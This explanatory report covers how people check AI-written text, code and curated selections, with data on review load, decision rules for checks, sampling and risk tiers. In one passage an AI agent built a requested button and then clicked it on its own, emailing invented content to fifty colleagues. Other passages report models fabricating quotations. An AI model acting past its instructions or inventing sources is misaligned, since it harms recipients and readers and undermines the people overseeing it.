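# Overseeing AI systems that write, code and select: how to check delegated intellectual work

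## The work being delegated and the terms used to describe it

Delegation means giving an AI system work to do, with varying amounts of human checking of the result. Oversight is how people set, check, correct and take responsibility for that work. Editors have long commissioned articles from freelancers, and senior engineers have long read junior engineers' code. But those practices developed among human workers, who mostly write more slowly than their colleagues can read.

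AI systems now do a large share of three kinds of work that used to pass through such arrangements: writing, coding and curation.

Newspaper weather reports are a plain example of delegated writing. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 online articles from the summer of 2025 through an AI-text detector, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text, or how much of it. At Advance Publications, a newspaper chain, the detector flagged 81% of the weather coverage. Weather reports are among the safest kinds of writing to delegate because a forecast is mostly numbers turned into sentences.

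The coding example comes from Google. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes a new feature, including a rewritten dashboard, that her team built with the help of AI agents. The proposed change was many screens long, and no single reviewer could understand all of it. When the team tried to split it up, the pieces depended on one another, and by the end of the week the main version of the software was broken.

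Curation means choosing, ranking or summarising works for an audience. According to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Google is merging its machine-written search summaries (AI Overviews), its conversational search (AI Mode) and its traditional results list into one experience. One system then both selects which of other people's pages a reader sees and summarises them.

### How the systems work, and how people normally check

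A language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of existing writing. They then tune it on instructions and answers, and after that on the preferences of human raters. Juzek (2026) points out in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* that these raters reward other properties besides correctness. Generating text this way does not by itself involve checking whether a sentence is true. A model can therefore produce a fabricated source (a reference, quotation or document that it presents as real but that does not exist) as fluently as a genuine one.

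A coding agent is an AI system that plans and makes changes to software over many steps, using tools. For example, when a developer asks for a new button on a page, the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. Earlier tools mainly completed the code a programmer was typing. In *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Jacobs lists migrations of whole codebases and large restructurings among the jobs that companies now hand to agents.

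A change usually enters the shared code through a pull request, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A pull request is a proposed change that its author submits for review before anyone merges (accepts) it. Automated tests run on the proposal. A colleague looks at the added and removed lines, writes comments, asks for revisions and eventually approves. If that person leaves at least one written comment, they have done a substantive review. A human approval without any comment is a silent approval, and the reviewer may have read the change carefully or not at all.

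Publishing divides similar checks among more people. An editor commissions a piece, the writer files a draft, the editor queries its argument and structure, and the writer revises it. Where the publication can afford one, a fact-checker checks the piece against its sources. A copy-editor then fixes the language, and someone approves the final version. If an error is still published, the publication prints a correction under its own name. At a small local paper, one person may do all of these jobs.

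### Degrees of delegation and functions of oversight

Four degrees of delegation cover most cases. Under *suggestion*, a person does the work and accepts or rejects what the model offers. Under *full review*, the model drafts and a person reads everything before it is released. Under *sampled review*, the system produces work in bulk and a person checks a fraction of it. For example, an editor might read 200 of a shop's 10,000 machine-written product descriptions. Under *unreviewed release*, the output goes straight to its users. A search summary that a model writes at the moment of the query almost necessarily falls into this category, since no editor can read it before the person who asked.

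Work can move from one degree of delegation to another without anyone deciding that it should. Boonstra describes "approval fatigue" on her team, in which developers who face a constant stream of small requests start clicking Approve by reflex. The work still formally counts as fully reviewed, but it is in practice released without review. The habit is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it warrants.

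Oversight has four functions: setting the task, finding errors, correcting them, and answering for the result. An accident that Boonstra recounts shows how someone can set a task without checking for errors before the agent acts. She asked an agent, running in a mode that approves actions automatically, to create a button for an email agent. The agent made the button and then clicked it. Because she had not specified an address, the system connected to an obsolete one that had no safeguards, and fifty colleagues received emails full of invented content.

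Her instruction had left a gap, and nobody checked for errors between the click and the emails. Afterwards, she added a policy engine that verifies permission before any tool runs, replaced real names and addresses in the templates with placeholders, and removed the old agents. She also took responsibility for the accident publicly, under her own name.

Software can do some of the checking. An AI reviewer is an AI system that people use to check work, whether a person or a machine produced it. The reviewer and the system it checks may make correlated errors, which are mistakes that two systems tend to make on the same items, so that one fails to catch the other's. Answering for the result is a different kind of task from checking it. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) argues that machines cannot carry responsibility, so people have to be able to understand what machines produce. He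 also reports that more and more developers tell him they no longer know what is in their own codebase. This is comprehension debt, the growing gap between the code an organisation runs and the code its people understand. In publishing, a person who answers for a work may also need a provenance record, which is evidence of how the work was made, such as drafts, version history or logs of AI use.

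### How much code AI writes

Google says AI generated 25% of its new code in 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Keegan quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai's condition that all of this code is "approved by engineers". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* instead reports that human developers review it. These claims differ because an engineer could approve code without comment and still satisfy Pichai's wording.

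Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, has reported higher but varying shares. About a month after Google's announcement, Anthropic's finance chief said "90%-plus" on a podcast (Thubron, *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*). In June the company's figure was over 80% of merged code (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). By October it was above 90% again, this time of "contributions" to the code in September, according to the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. Anthropic probably did not count the same thing each time. It also sells a coding agent, so publishing a high figure advertises its product. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company does not define a contribution in the prospectus, and does not disclose how much of the code reaches production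 without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

Writing code is also a narrower task than running a project. By another of Anthropic's own measures, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Nobody has measured the share of code that AI generates across the whole software industry. The closest substitute is Sonar's survey of 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, which EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites alongside Google's claim. The figures below can't be ranked against each other because, as the "Share of what" entries show, they are not all shares of the same thing.

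| Who | When | Share | Share of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | new code | Semafor |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | over 80% | merged code | Ghosh |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | over 90% | "contributions", undefined | Infobae |
| Snap | April 2026 | at least 65% | new code | Jacobs |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | code in some projects | Jacobs |
| Chime | spring 2026 | 84% | shipped code, AI-assisted | Thubron |
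| Sonar's respondents | 2025 | 42% | own code, AI-generated or significantly AI-assisted (their estimate) | EconoTimes |

### How much text AI writes

Anyone can estimate how much published text is machine-written by running a detector over public pages. In the newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues, the detector flagged 9.1% of articles, 5.2% as machine-written and 3.9% as mixed. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Those articles are more than a year old, so the current share may well be higher. Outside English, the evidence is mostly indirect. Juzek found that words which models overuse became more common in news writing in 26 of 34 languages between 2020–21 and 2023–24. This hints at homogenisation (works by different authors becoming more alike in wording, structure or ideas), but it doesn't show what share of articles is machine-written.

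Two estimates of how much web text involves AI appear to conflict. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of all crawlable pages in August 2026 held AI-generated or AI-edited text. Among pages wholly in English, the share was 32.8%. Both studies used the same web archive and relied mainly or wholly on the same detector.

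Part of the gap arises because Bestvater and colleagues counted flags, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for the machine text that detectors miss. But in Visokay and colleagues' tests, the detector both teams used caught about 72% of fully machine-written English text, and dividing 10% by 0.72 gives only 14%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how strictly each team set the detector. Almost every flag on a page from before ChatGPT must be a mistake, so those pages show each setting's false positive rate, the share of human-written works that a detector wrongly flags as machine-written. Bestvater and colleagues' setting flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, while Visokay and colleagues' flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from 2019 to 2021. The looser setting makes more such mistakes, which Visokay and colleagues then removed statistically, but it presumably also catches more text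 that a machine only lightly edited. A fair range for English pages is therefore a tenth to a third, depending on how much machine editing one wants to count.

Bestvater and colleagues put the share of machine text at over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. This estimate is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center, where the team works, warns that they are not a random subset. The growth of the share is clearer than its size. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the overall share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. The share is higher on the least-linked sites (27.5%) than on the most central ones (11.6%), so a researcher who checks a fact on an obscure site is more likely to encounter machine text.

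### Cheap to produce, slow to judge

This volume of work creates the main difficulty, because plausible work is now easy to produce but judging it still takes time and knowledge. Ronacher argues that when work arrives faster than reviewers clear it, the backlog keeps growing, and a bigger queue doesn't help. In February 2026 the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests. In a backlog that size, some proposals go out of date before anyone can merge them. The number of book releases has also grown.

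Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic figures showing that the code each engineer added per day in the three months to the end of September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If one colleague must read every change, engineers must on average read as much code as they add. At the same reading speed, someone who spent twenty minutes a day on reviews in 2024 would now need fifteen hours. Volume is a crude measure of reviewing work, since much of the new code may be tests or boilerplate that people can skim, and Claude does some of the reviewing at Anthropic. Even so, nobody is reading 45 times as much code as carefully as before.

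Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic as saying that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. This figure alone does not prove that people are overloaded, because a person who runs five agents and attends to one at a time could easily leave each of them idle for 80% of the day. However, Anthropic does name human attention and judgement as the emerging limit on productivity, according to Inc. Russia.

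Better models might ease the problem by making fewer mistakes. Boonstra thinks the ratio of bugs to code stays constant as output grows. Free Press Journal, citing another outlet, reports that Google teams using a new model shipped 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. Both claims come from inside Google, without supporting data. At Anthropic's reported growth, errors per line would have to fall 45-fold to keep the number of errors per engineer from rising.

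Reviewers used to save time by looking at the surface first. Misspelt names in a manuscript, or inconsistent naming and missing tests in code, gave them reason to suspect the facts or the logic as well, because the same hurried person had produced both. That link doesn't hold for language models, which produce polished work as easily as rough work, and whose training on raters' preferences favours polish whether or not the content is right. In Boonstra's example, a colleague renames something in a shared file, and an agent working from yesterday's copy writes a call to a function that no longer exists. The new code can look immaculate, and a reviewer can find the fault only by running it or knowing about the change.

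When a model polishes every submission, reviewers can no longer use visible slips to find careless work. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 100 submissions are careless, and that slips appear in 14 of those 20 and in 8 of the 80 careful ones. An editor who closely reads only the 22 submissions with slips will catch 14 of the 20 careless ones. If a model removes the slips from all 100, an editor who reads 22 at random will catch four or five on average. To catch 14 again, the editor would have to read about 70.

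Signs of machine writing do not show whether a text is correct. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes were about twice as common on the web as in 2023, but em dashes are at most evidence of who wrote a sentence, and a weather report full of them may still have every temperature right.

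## Deciding how much checking each piece of work needs

Reviewers who can't read everything carefully have to ration their attention. The most detailed record of this comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026.

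### What happened when one company doubled its output

Developers at the company started using AI in different months. Some started before the target and many after it, and 113 of the 564 in the main analysis never did, according to the tool logs. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person's first month with AI, and set the change against other developers' output in the same months. A plain before-and-after comparison would reveal little about AI's effect, because the target, new models and holidays reached everyone at the same time. If everyone had reacted to the target by splitting work into smaller pull requests, other developers' pull request counts would have risen too, and the comparison would have cancelled out that increase.

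This estimate is valid only if the new users' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' without AI. Output was flat in the months before people started using AI, which supports that assumption. The estimate would still be distorted if a developer took up AI and began working longer hours in the same month, but extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level under the stricter of the team's two main models. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

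By then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests, and review had changed a great deal.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 200 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with substantive review | about 39% | about 21% |
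| Share with silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These review figures are a single series for the whole company and are not part of the staggered comparison, so He and colleagues only describe the change and don't estimate how much of it AI caused.

People did about two-thirds more substantive reviews in total, even though the share of pull requests that got one fell. If the starting shares hold for early 2025, then for every 39 pull requests that got a substantive review at the start, about 65 got one in April 2026. On the same scale, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The extra substantive reviews therefore probably came mainly from having more reviewers, while most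 of the added load on each reviewer was approvals without comment.

Careful review didn't get faster either. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more pull requests skipped substantive review.

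### What a flat revert rate leaves open

Despite this, the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. If the missing reviews had been catching many serious and obvious faults, those faults would have reached users and engineers would have reverted far more changes. The decline is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

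It is much weaker evidence about hidden defects. An engineer reverts a change only after someone has noticed a problem, traced it to that change and decided that undoing it is better than patching it. A rounding error that affects one invoice in ten thousand may go unnoticed for a year. Code that works but that nobody can maintain never triggers a revert. Defects are also more likely to go unnoticed when fewer people read the code.

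At the usage levels of April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. This increase is harder to interpret because He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repair old defects or new ones. They found that developers were about as likely to open a new feature as a fix within a week or two of merging AI-written code. But this test only counts fixes by the same developer in the same repository, and it misses defects that take longer than two weeks to surface.

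The company was also close to a best case, with many new repositories and no cap on its AI budget. He and his colleagues advise others to decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and track which code people no longer read. Deciding which pull requests can skip review requires a way to tell when a review is worth having.

### When a check pays for itself

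A check is worth doing when the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost:

**chance of an error × chance the check finds it × loss if the error gets through > cost of checking**

Suppose 2% of items contain an error, a reviewer finds 60% of the errors, and each check costs $40 of the reviewer's time. If an error that gets through costs $5,000, a check prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60 of loss on average, so it is worth doing. If the error costs $1,000, a check prevents only $12 of loss, which is $28 less than the check costs. A check breaks even when an error costs about $3,333.

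The loss from an error has to include harm to readers and users. A publisher that counts only its own losses will find it rational to release errors that harm other people.

The chance of finding an error matters as much as the stakes, so a reflexive click on Approve isn't worth the time, even though it is quick. If the click takes $2 of someone's time and catches 1% of errors, it prevents an average of $1 of loss on the $5,000 item. It also records that a person approved the work, so everyone who handles it later may check it less.

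*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) sets out a formal model that adds the cost of putting errors right. The expected cost of a delegated task is

C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × C_w

where C_a is the cost of running the AI system, C_v(s) is the cost of checking to depth s, 1 − p_a is the chance of an error, φ(s) is the chance that a check of that depth finds it, and C_w is the cost of a worker redoing the task. In the example above, if redoing the item costs $500, catching an error saves $500 less than it seemed to, and the break-even loss rises to about $3,833. (If the organisation would have to redo the item anyway once the error came out, the $500 is already part of the loss and the original figure stands.)

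Checking is also a matter of degree in this model. Reviewers find the obvious errors early, but deeper checking requires them to redo a calculation, consult outside sources or call in a specialist. Each further step is therefore worth taking only if the remaining errors it catches would cost more than the step itself. After the first reviewer has caught 60% of the errors, 0.8% of items still contain one. A second $40 review that catches 60% of those prevents an average loss of 0.008 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $24 per item, which is less than the review costs. The loss from each error would have to be about $8,333 to justify the second review, and probably more, because errors that survive a first review tend to be harder to find.

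Cheaper checks are worth running on work where an error would cost less. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on open-source code. The best one found 72% of known bugs for about $3 a review. If the work had a 2% chance of containing an error, that review would pay for itself when the error would cost more than roughly $200, not counting the time people spend reading the reviewer's comments.

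### Using a cheap check to ration an expensive one

A cheap check can also determine which items get the expensive one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy for combining them uses two cut-offs. Let w be the probability that an item is right, given the result of the cheap check, and measure all costs in units of the expensive check. There are three options:

- Accept the item. This costs a × (1 − w) on average, where a is the loss from accepting bad work.
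- Reject the item. This costs b × w on average, where b is the loss from throwing away good work.
- Pay for the expensive check, which costs 1.

Accepting is cheaper than the expensive check when w is above 1 − 1/a, and rejecting is cheaper when w is below 1/b. Between those two values the expensive check is the best choice. (When accepting and rejecting are both cheap enough, the middle band disappears and the expensive check never pays.)

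With a $40 check and a $1,000 loss from an accepted error, a is 25, so the editor should accept anything more than 96% likely to be right. If discarding sound work costs $200, b is 5, and the editor should reject anything less than 20% likely to be right. If the loss from an accepted error is $5,000 instead, the upper cut-off rises to 99.2%. The editor should therefore accept an item with a 2% chance of error without the full check when the loss is $1,000, but check it when the loss is $5,000, as under the simpler rule. This version assumes that the expensive check never misses anything.

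It also assumes that w is accurate. Suppose a model assigns 98% confidence to items that are right only 90% of the time. If each error loses $1,000, an editor who accepts them all will lose an average of $100 per item, and a $40 check on each would have been cheaper.

Both rules assume that an organisation can always buy more reviewing time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of reviewers grew only half as much as the work needed, and the typical reviewer commented on no more pull requests than before. When there aren't enough hours for every worthwhile check, reviewers should rank the checks by the loss each prevents per minute and work down the list. A ten-minute check that prevents $60 of loss comes before a one-hour check that prevents $200.

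### What a clean sample proves

When a system produces work in bulk, the usual way to estimate what share of the items contain an error is to check a random sample.

Often the sample contains no errors. Drug researchers use the rule of three when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, and the same rule applies here. If n random items contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So 300 items without an error put the upper bound at about 1%. This works because, at an error rate of p, the chance of drawing n items without an error is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the sample would contain at least one error more than 95% of the time.

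For the shop with 10,000 machine-written product descriptions, a sample of 200 with no errors gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the error rate, so up to 150 of the descriptions could still be wrong.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30, and warns that a finding of zero events also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. An editor can correct for this by dividing the upper bound by the share of errors the reviewer finds. If a reviewer finds 60% of errors, 300 items with no errors found support an upper bound of 1.7%. The editor can estimate that share by planting known errors in a batch and counting how many the reviewers find.

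The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age groups and sexes in drug trials. If only 30 of the 300 clean descriptions were of food, the bound for food is 10%, and the other 270 do not lower it. An editor who cares about food has to sample more food descriptions.

Sampling works worst for rare errors. Suppose one description in 1,000 leaves out an allergen. The shop's 10,000 descriptions would then contain about ten such errors, but a random sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of containing one (1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%). The editor would need to draw about 3,000 descriptions for a 95% chance of including one, and would still have to notice it. When a rare error could do serious harm, searching for it directly makes more sense, for example by comparing every food description with the supplier's ingredient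 list.

A sample can also settle whether to keep checking every item. It measures how often the check finds an error, which is the product of the first two factors in the decision rule. After 300 clean items, that rate is at most about 1%, so if an error would lose $5,000, the check might still be preventing up to $50 of loss per item, more than its $40 cost. The editor can stop after 3 × 5,000 / 40 = 375 clean items. For a $1,000 loss, 75 are enough. However, reviewers who skim will also find 375 clean items. The editor would be right to stop paying for that careless check, but the descriptions might still be full of errors that a better one would find.

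If the sample contains an error, the upper bound rises, to about 1.6% for one error in 300. Factories decide in advance how many defects a sample may contain before they reject the whole batch, and editors can do the same. Editors should also look for the cause of an error, because machine errors often share one. If a badly worded instruction made the system invent one warranty period, it has probably invented others, and a text search will find them faster than further sampling. For the same reason, the count should start again whenever someone changes the model or its instructions.

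### Triage by effort and triage by harm

Reviewers who sample work at random spend as much time on harmless items as on dangerous ones. Triage means ranking the items by a prediction, such as the review effort each will need, and giving the most attention to those at the top. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage model built from 33,707 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to open-source projects. The model uses information available at submission, such as the number of changed lines and the types of file, to predict which pull requests will be in the top 20% for review effort.

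Maintainers who look only at the fifth of pull requests that the model ranks highest will find 69% of the high-effort ones. If 200 of 1,000 pull requests were high-effort, they would find 138, compared with about 40 in a random fifth. The model ranks a high-effort pull request above an ordinary one 96% of the time. This drops to 83% on repositories that were not in the training data, and a team that adopts such a model should expect a result closer to that. Ranking by size alone achieves 65% on new repositories. The agents' own descriptions of their changes predicted effort barely better than guessing (52% compared with 50%).

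But effort here means the number of reviews and comments a pull request received, not the harm it could do. Renaming a function across 200 files may start a long discussion and break nothing, while a one-line change to a permission check may receive no comments and expose every customer's records. Silent approvals make the problem worse, because a pull request approved without comment counts as low-effort whatever was wrong with it. In the data, 28% of pull requests were merged within a minute, which is hardly enough time to read them.

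Dao and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They found that their model misses small, safe-looking pull requests that stall because the agent can't handle subjective feedback, and they call for models that catch subtle logic bugs. They also warn that a gate based on size could penalise large but necessary restructurings, and suggest exceptions for pull requests linked to a known issue. Their model is useful for protecting maintainers from time-consuming submissions, but a team that wants to predict what could go wrong needs a model trained on past failures.

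*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's score for predicting how likely a code change is to cause a production incident. For example, the researchers say it can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all changes.

A score like that can change the result of the decision rule. Suppose that 0.5% of changes cause an incident costing $10,000, and that a $40 review finds 60% of the faults. Reviewing a randomly chosen change prevents an average of $30 in losses, so without a score no review is worth its cost. Now suppose the score flags a tenth of the changes, and 3% of those cause incidents. Reviewing a flagged change prevents an average of $180 in losses. Among the rest, the incident rate is about 0.2%, and a review prevents about $13. The team should review all the flagged changes and a sample of the rest.

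### From scores to risk tiers

Meta's system, RADAR, merges some changes without human review, depending on both their score and where they came from. Engineers can vet a fully specified mechanical transformation once and then let all its changes through. A stored set of instructions for an AI tool qualifies for approval only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no incidents, few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers. RADAR can then merge changes made with those instructions if they score among the safest 50%. Changes from other AI sources must be among the safest 20%, and the default for code that people wrote is the safest 5%.

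An AI reviewer also reads each AI-generated change and must find no sign of risk. Daily caps limit how much damage one faulty set of instructions can do, and a delay before merging gives people time to object. Some code, including anything under financial-reporting controls, is off limits however low its score.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time Adams and colleagues wrote. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. But the system selects changes for being safe, and safe changes would have caused few incidents under any kind of review, so these rates are weak evidence of how well it reviews. Adams and colleagues point out that the assignment was not random. Meta could find out whether dropping human review did any harm by sending a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers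 and comparing the two groups.

Skipping human review is therefore easiest to justify where little can go wrong. Based on their tests of AI reviewers, Yang and colleagues would likewise limit fully automated review to narrow, low-consequence changes.

The same approach works for text and selections, though publishers rarely have records as well organized as an incident log. They could reasonably start with a record of corrections and complaints, sorted by type of article. Editors should assign each item a tier based on the worst error that could plausibly occur in it, not on its genre. For example, a storm warning needs more checking than a routine forecast, though both are weather reports, because a missing evacuation notice could kill someone, while a wrong temperature is only a nuisance.

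Selections need slightly different treatment because one faulty ranking rule repeats its error for every user. The total loss may be large even if each user loses very little, so reviewers usually need to check the rule and a sample of its results. Search summaries go out unreviewed, but the operator can withhold them for topics in the upper tiers and show ordinary results instead.

The tiers below are a proposal based on the decision rule, and each organisation will need to apply the rule using its own losses. The lower tiers also need checks on a random sample of items, because this is the only way to discover that someone has put an item in the wrong tier.

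| Tier and worst plausible error | Text | Code | Selections | Minimum checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low:** cheap and easy to undo | Routine forecast; description of a phone case | Formatting; removal of unused code | Links to related articles | Automated checks on every item; a person reads a random sample |
| **Moderate:** costs money or needs a public correction | Match report; company newsletter | New feature that engineers can switch off at once | Picks for a books newsletter; summary of customer reviews | Automated checks on every item; a person reviews whatever a risk score flags, plus a random sample of the rest |
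| **High:** harms people or is hard to undo | Article accusing a named person; legal advice | Payments, log-in, personal data, deletion of records | Shortlist of job applicants | Substantive review of every item before release, by someone who knows the subject |
| **Severe:** could cost a life | Storm warning; drug dosage instructions | Control software for a medical device | Order in which patients receive treatment | A person does the work and the model only suggests; a second person checks it independently |

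## Checking the facts, quotations and meaning of machine-written text

An editor can read a text closely and still miss false quotations. *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about how AI affects what people believe, went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes before it came out in May 2026. A week later, the New York Times reported that it contained quotations made up by AI. Rosenbaum (2026) gives the final count in *I wrote The Future of Truth* as 26 quotations that did not hold up. He recalls that dead links and false reference numbers were easy to spot, but some errors that read smoothly survived.

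Editors who work on sense and style have little reason to question a false quotation if it reads smoothly and seems plausible. Someone has to check it against the source to find the error.

### Kinds of error

Machine-written text tends to go wrong in a few recognisable ways, and each needs its own check.

- *Fabricated sources* include invented quotations as well as invented references. An invented quotation may be entirely new, but it can also start as a real remark that the model rewords, or as a summary of someone's views that the model puts in quotation marks.
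- *Unsupported claims* cite a real source that does not back them up. Ethics Press' *Editorial Standards*, an academic publisher's policy, warns of real works cited for arguments they never made, and of details from several genuine sources combined into something that appears in none of them.
- *Outdated facts* used to be true. A model may repeat what was in its training data, and a model that searches the web may pick up an old page.
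- *Unattributed copying* means that the model reproduces another writer's sentences without credit.
- *Changes of meaning* happen when a model edits a text and the new version no longer makes the point its author intended.

### How such errors got into print in 2026

Rosenbaum's book contained at least two of these. The Daily Beast's *Author Busted Using Fake AI-Generated Quotes in Book Critiquing AI* reports that the technology journalist Kara Swisher denied saying the words the book attributed to her. The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that quotations attributed to her own book weren't in it and were also wrong. Meredith Broussard did say the line attributed to her, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book Rosenbaum cited. A checker who searched the web for Broussard's sentence might have found the interview and approved the quotation. The checker would have had to open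 the cited book to notice that the sentence wasn't there.

The number of known errors also grew after the first report. The Times had found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations, according to Futurism's *Book About AI's Effects on the "Future of Truth*, and Rosenbaum initially admitted to "a handful". The later figure was 26. An editor who learns of one invented quotation should therefore assume there are more and check every quotation.

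Rosenbaum marked the notes that came from AI and sent them through a fact-checker and copy editors, according to AI Directory's summary of an interview with him. He now also says that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. If he is right, a quotation could have been correct when it was checked and wrong by the time the book went to the printer. Marking the research notes would not have helped with that, so the last check has to be on the final text. This is his own account, and he has an obvious reason to blame the software, although he accepts responsibility for the errors.

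The case of Matt Goodwin, a British political commentator, is more disputed. Green's opinion column *AI Doesn't Have To Ruin Publishing* describes fake quotations from the Roman writers Cicero and Livy in Goodwin's self-published *Suicide of a Nation*, along with a BBC report that does not exist. According to Green, Goodwin first denied using AI, then said he had used it responsibly to generate datasets, which he had verified by "cross-checking the data with official datasets". That check may well cover the book's statistics, but it can't verify the quotations.

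Columbia Journalism Review noted that a few web addresses in Goodwin's citations appeared to have "ChatGPT" left in them. Such an address suggests that someone copied the link from a chatbot. The page may still be real and support the claim, so the trace is only a reason to open the link.

The New York Times admitted in March that Alex Preston, a freelance critic, had used AI on a review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*, and parts of his text were copied from an earlier review in the Guardian. Preston said he had used "an AI editing tool improperly on a draft". Green found no invented facts in the review. A fact-checker could have confirmed every statement and approved the review, because copied sentences can be accurate.

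Errors can also enter after the author has finished. The A.V. Club's *Read This* summarises a Wired feature in which bestselling authors complained anonymously about their publishers' use of AI. One said the marketing copy for a novel contained quotations that were not in the novel, and that the publisher "gaslit" them when they complained. Others suspected AI was behind revisions that didn't entirely make sense. Nobody has confirmed these reports, and the complaint about revisions is partly guesswork. But false quotations like these are easy to catch, since a publisher can search the manuscript for each quoted line.

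Newsrooms that know the technology well have made the same mistakes. Ars Technica, a technology site, withdrew an article that attributed invented quotations to a real person, Scott Shambaugh. It then fired its senior AI reporter, according to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026). In an editor's note quoted by 404 Media, the site said its rules already allowed AI-generated material only when it was clearly labelled and used for demonstration. The editor of another site, WinBuzzer, admitted to EFF, a digital-rights group, that quotations he had attributed to EFF staff were fake. One of them came with a dead link, so clicking it would have exposed the fabrication.

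Book publishers depend even more on the author's word. Editors rely on authors to attest that their work is accurate and original, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. As a result, often nobody but the author has looked at the sources before a book is published.

### How often these errors occur

Scandals don't show how common errors are, because nobody reports the articles that turned out fine. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, measured how often AI answers about the news have problems. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies,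 including outdated information, affected 20%.

The companies have since replaced those models, so the percentages are probably out of date. They are also rates per answer, and a longer text can contain more errors. If a short answer has a 20% chance of a major inaccuracy, an article made of five such answers has a 67% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8^5), assuming the errors are independent.

Audits of reference lists give much lower figures, partly because they check for only one kind of error. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, published a scan of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It confirmed about 100 fabricated citations in about 50 papers, or 1% of those accepted, all of which expert reviewers had read. The scan did not count real papers cited for things they don't show, so the share of papers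 with some kind of faulty citation is probably higher.

Ethics Press spot-checks the manuscripts it receives, and Rosenbaum's book, though a single case, offers a way to judge that method. The book has more than 400 citations. Suppose it had exactly 400, and that 26 of them were the bad quotations. An editor who checked 20 at random would have had about a 75% chance of finding at least one bad one, but on average would have found only one or two and left about two dozen in the book. A spot check of that size is a decent way to decide whether a manuscript needs a full check, but it cannot replace one.

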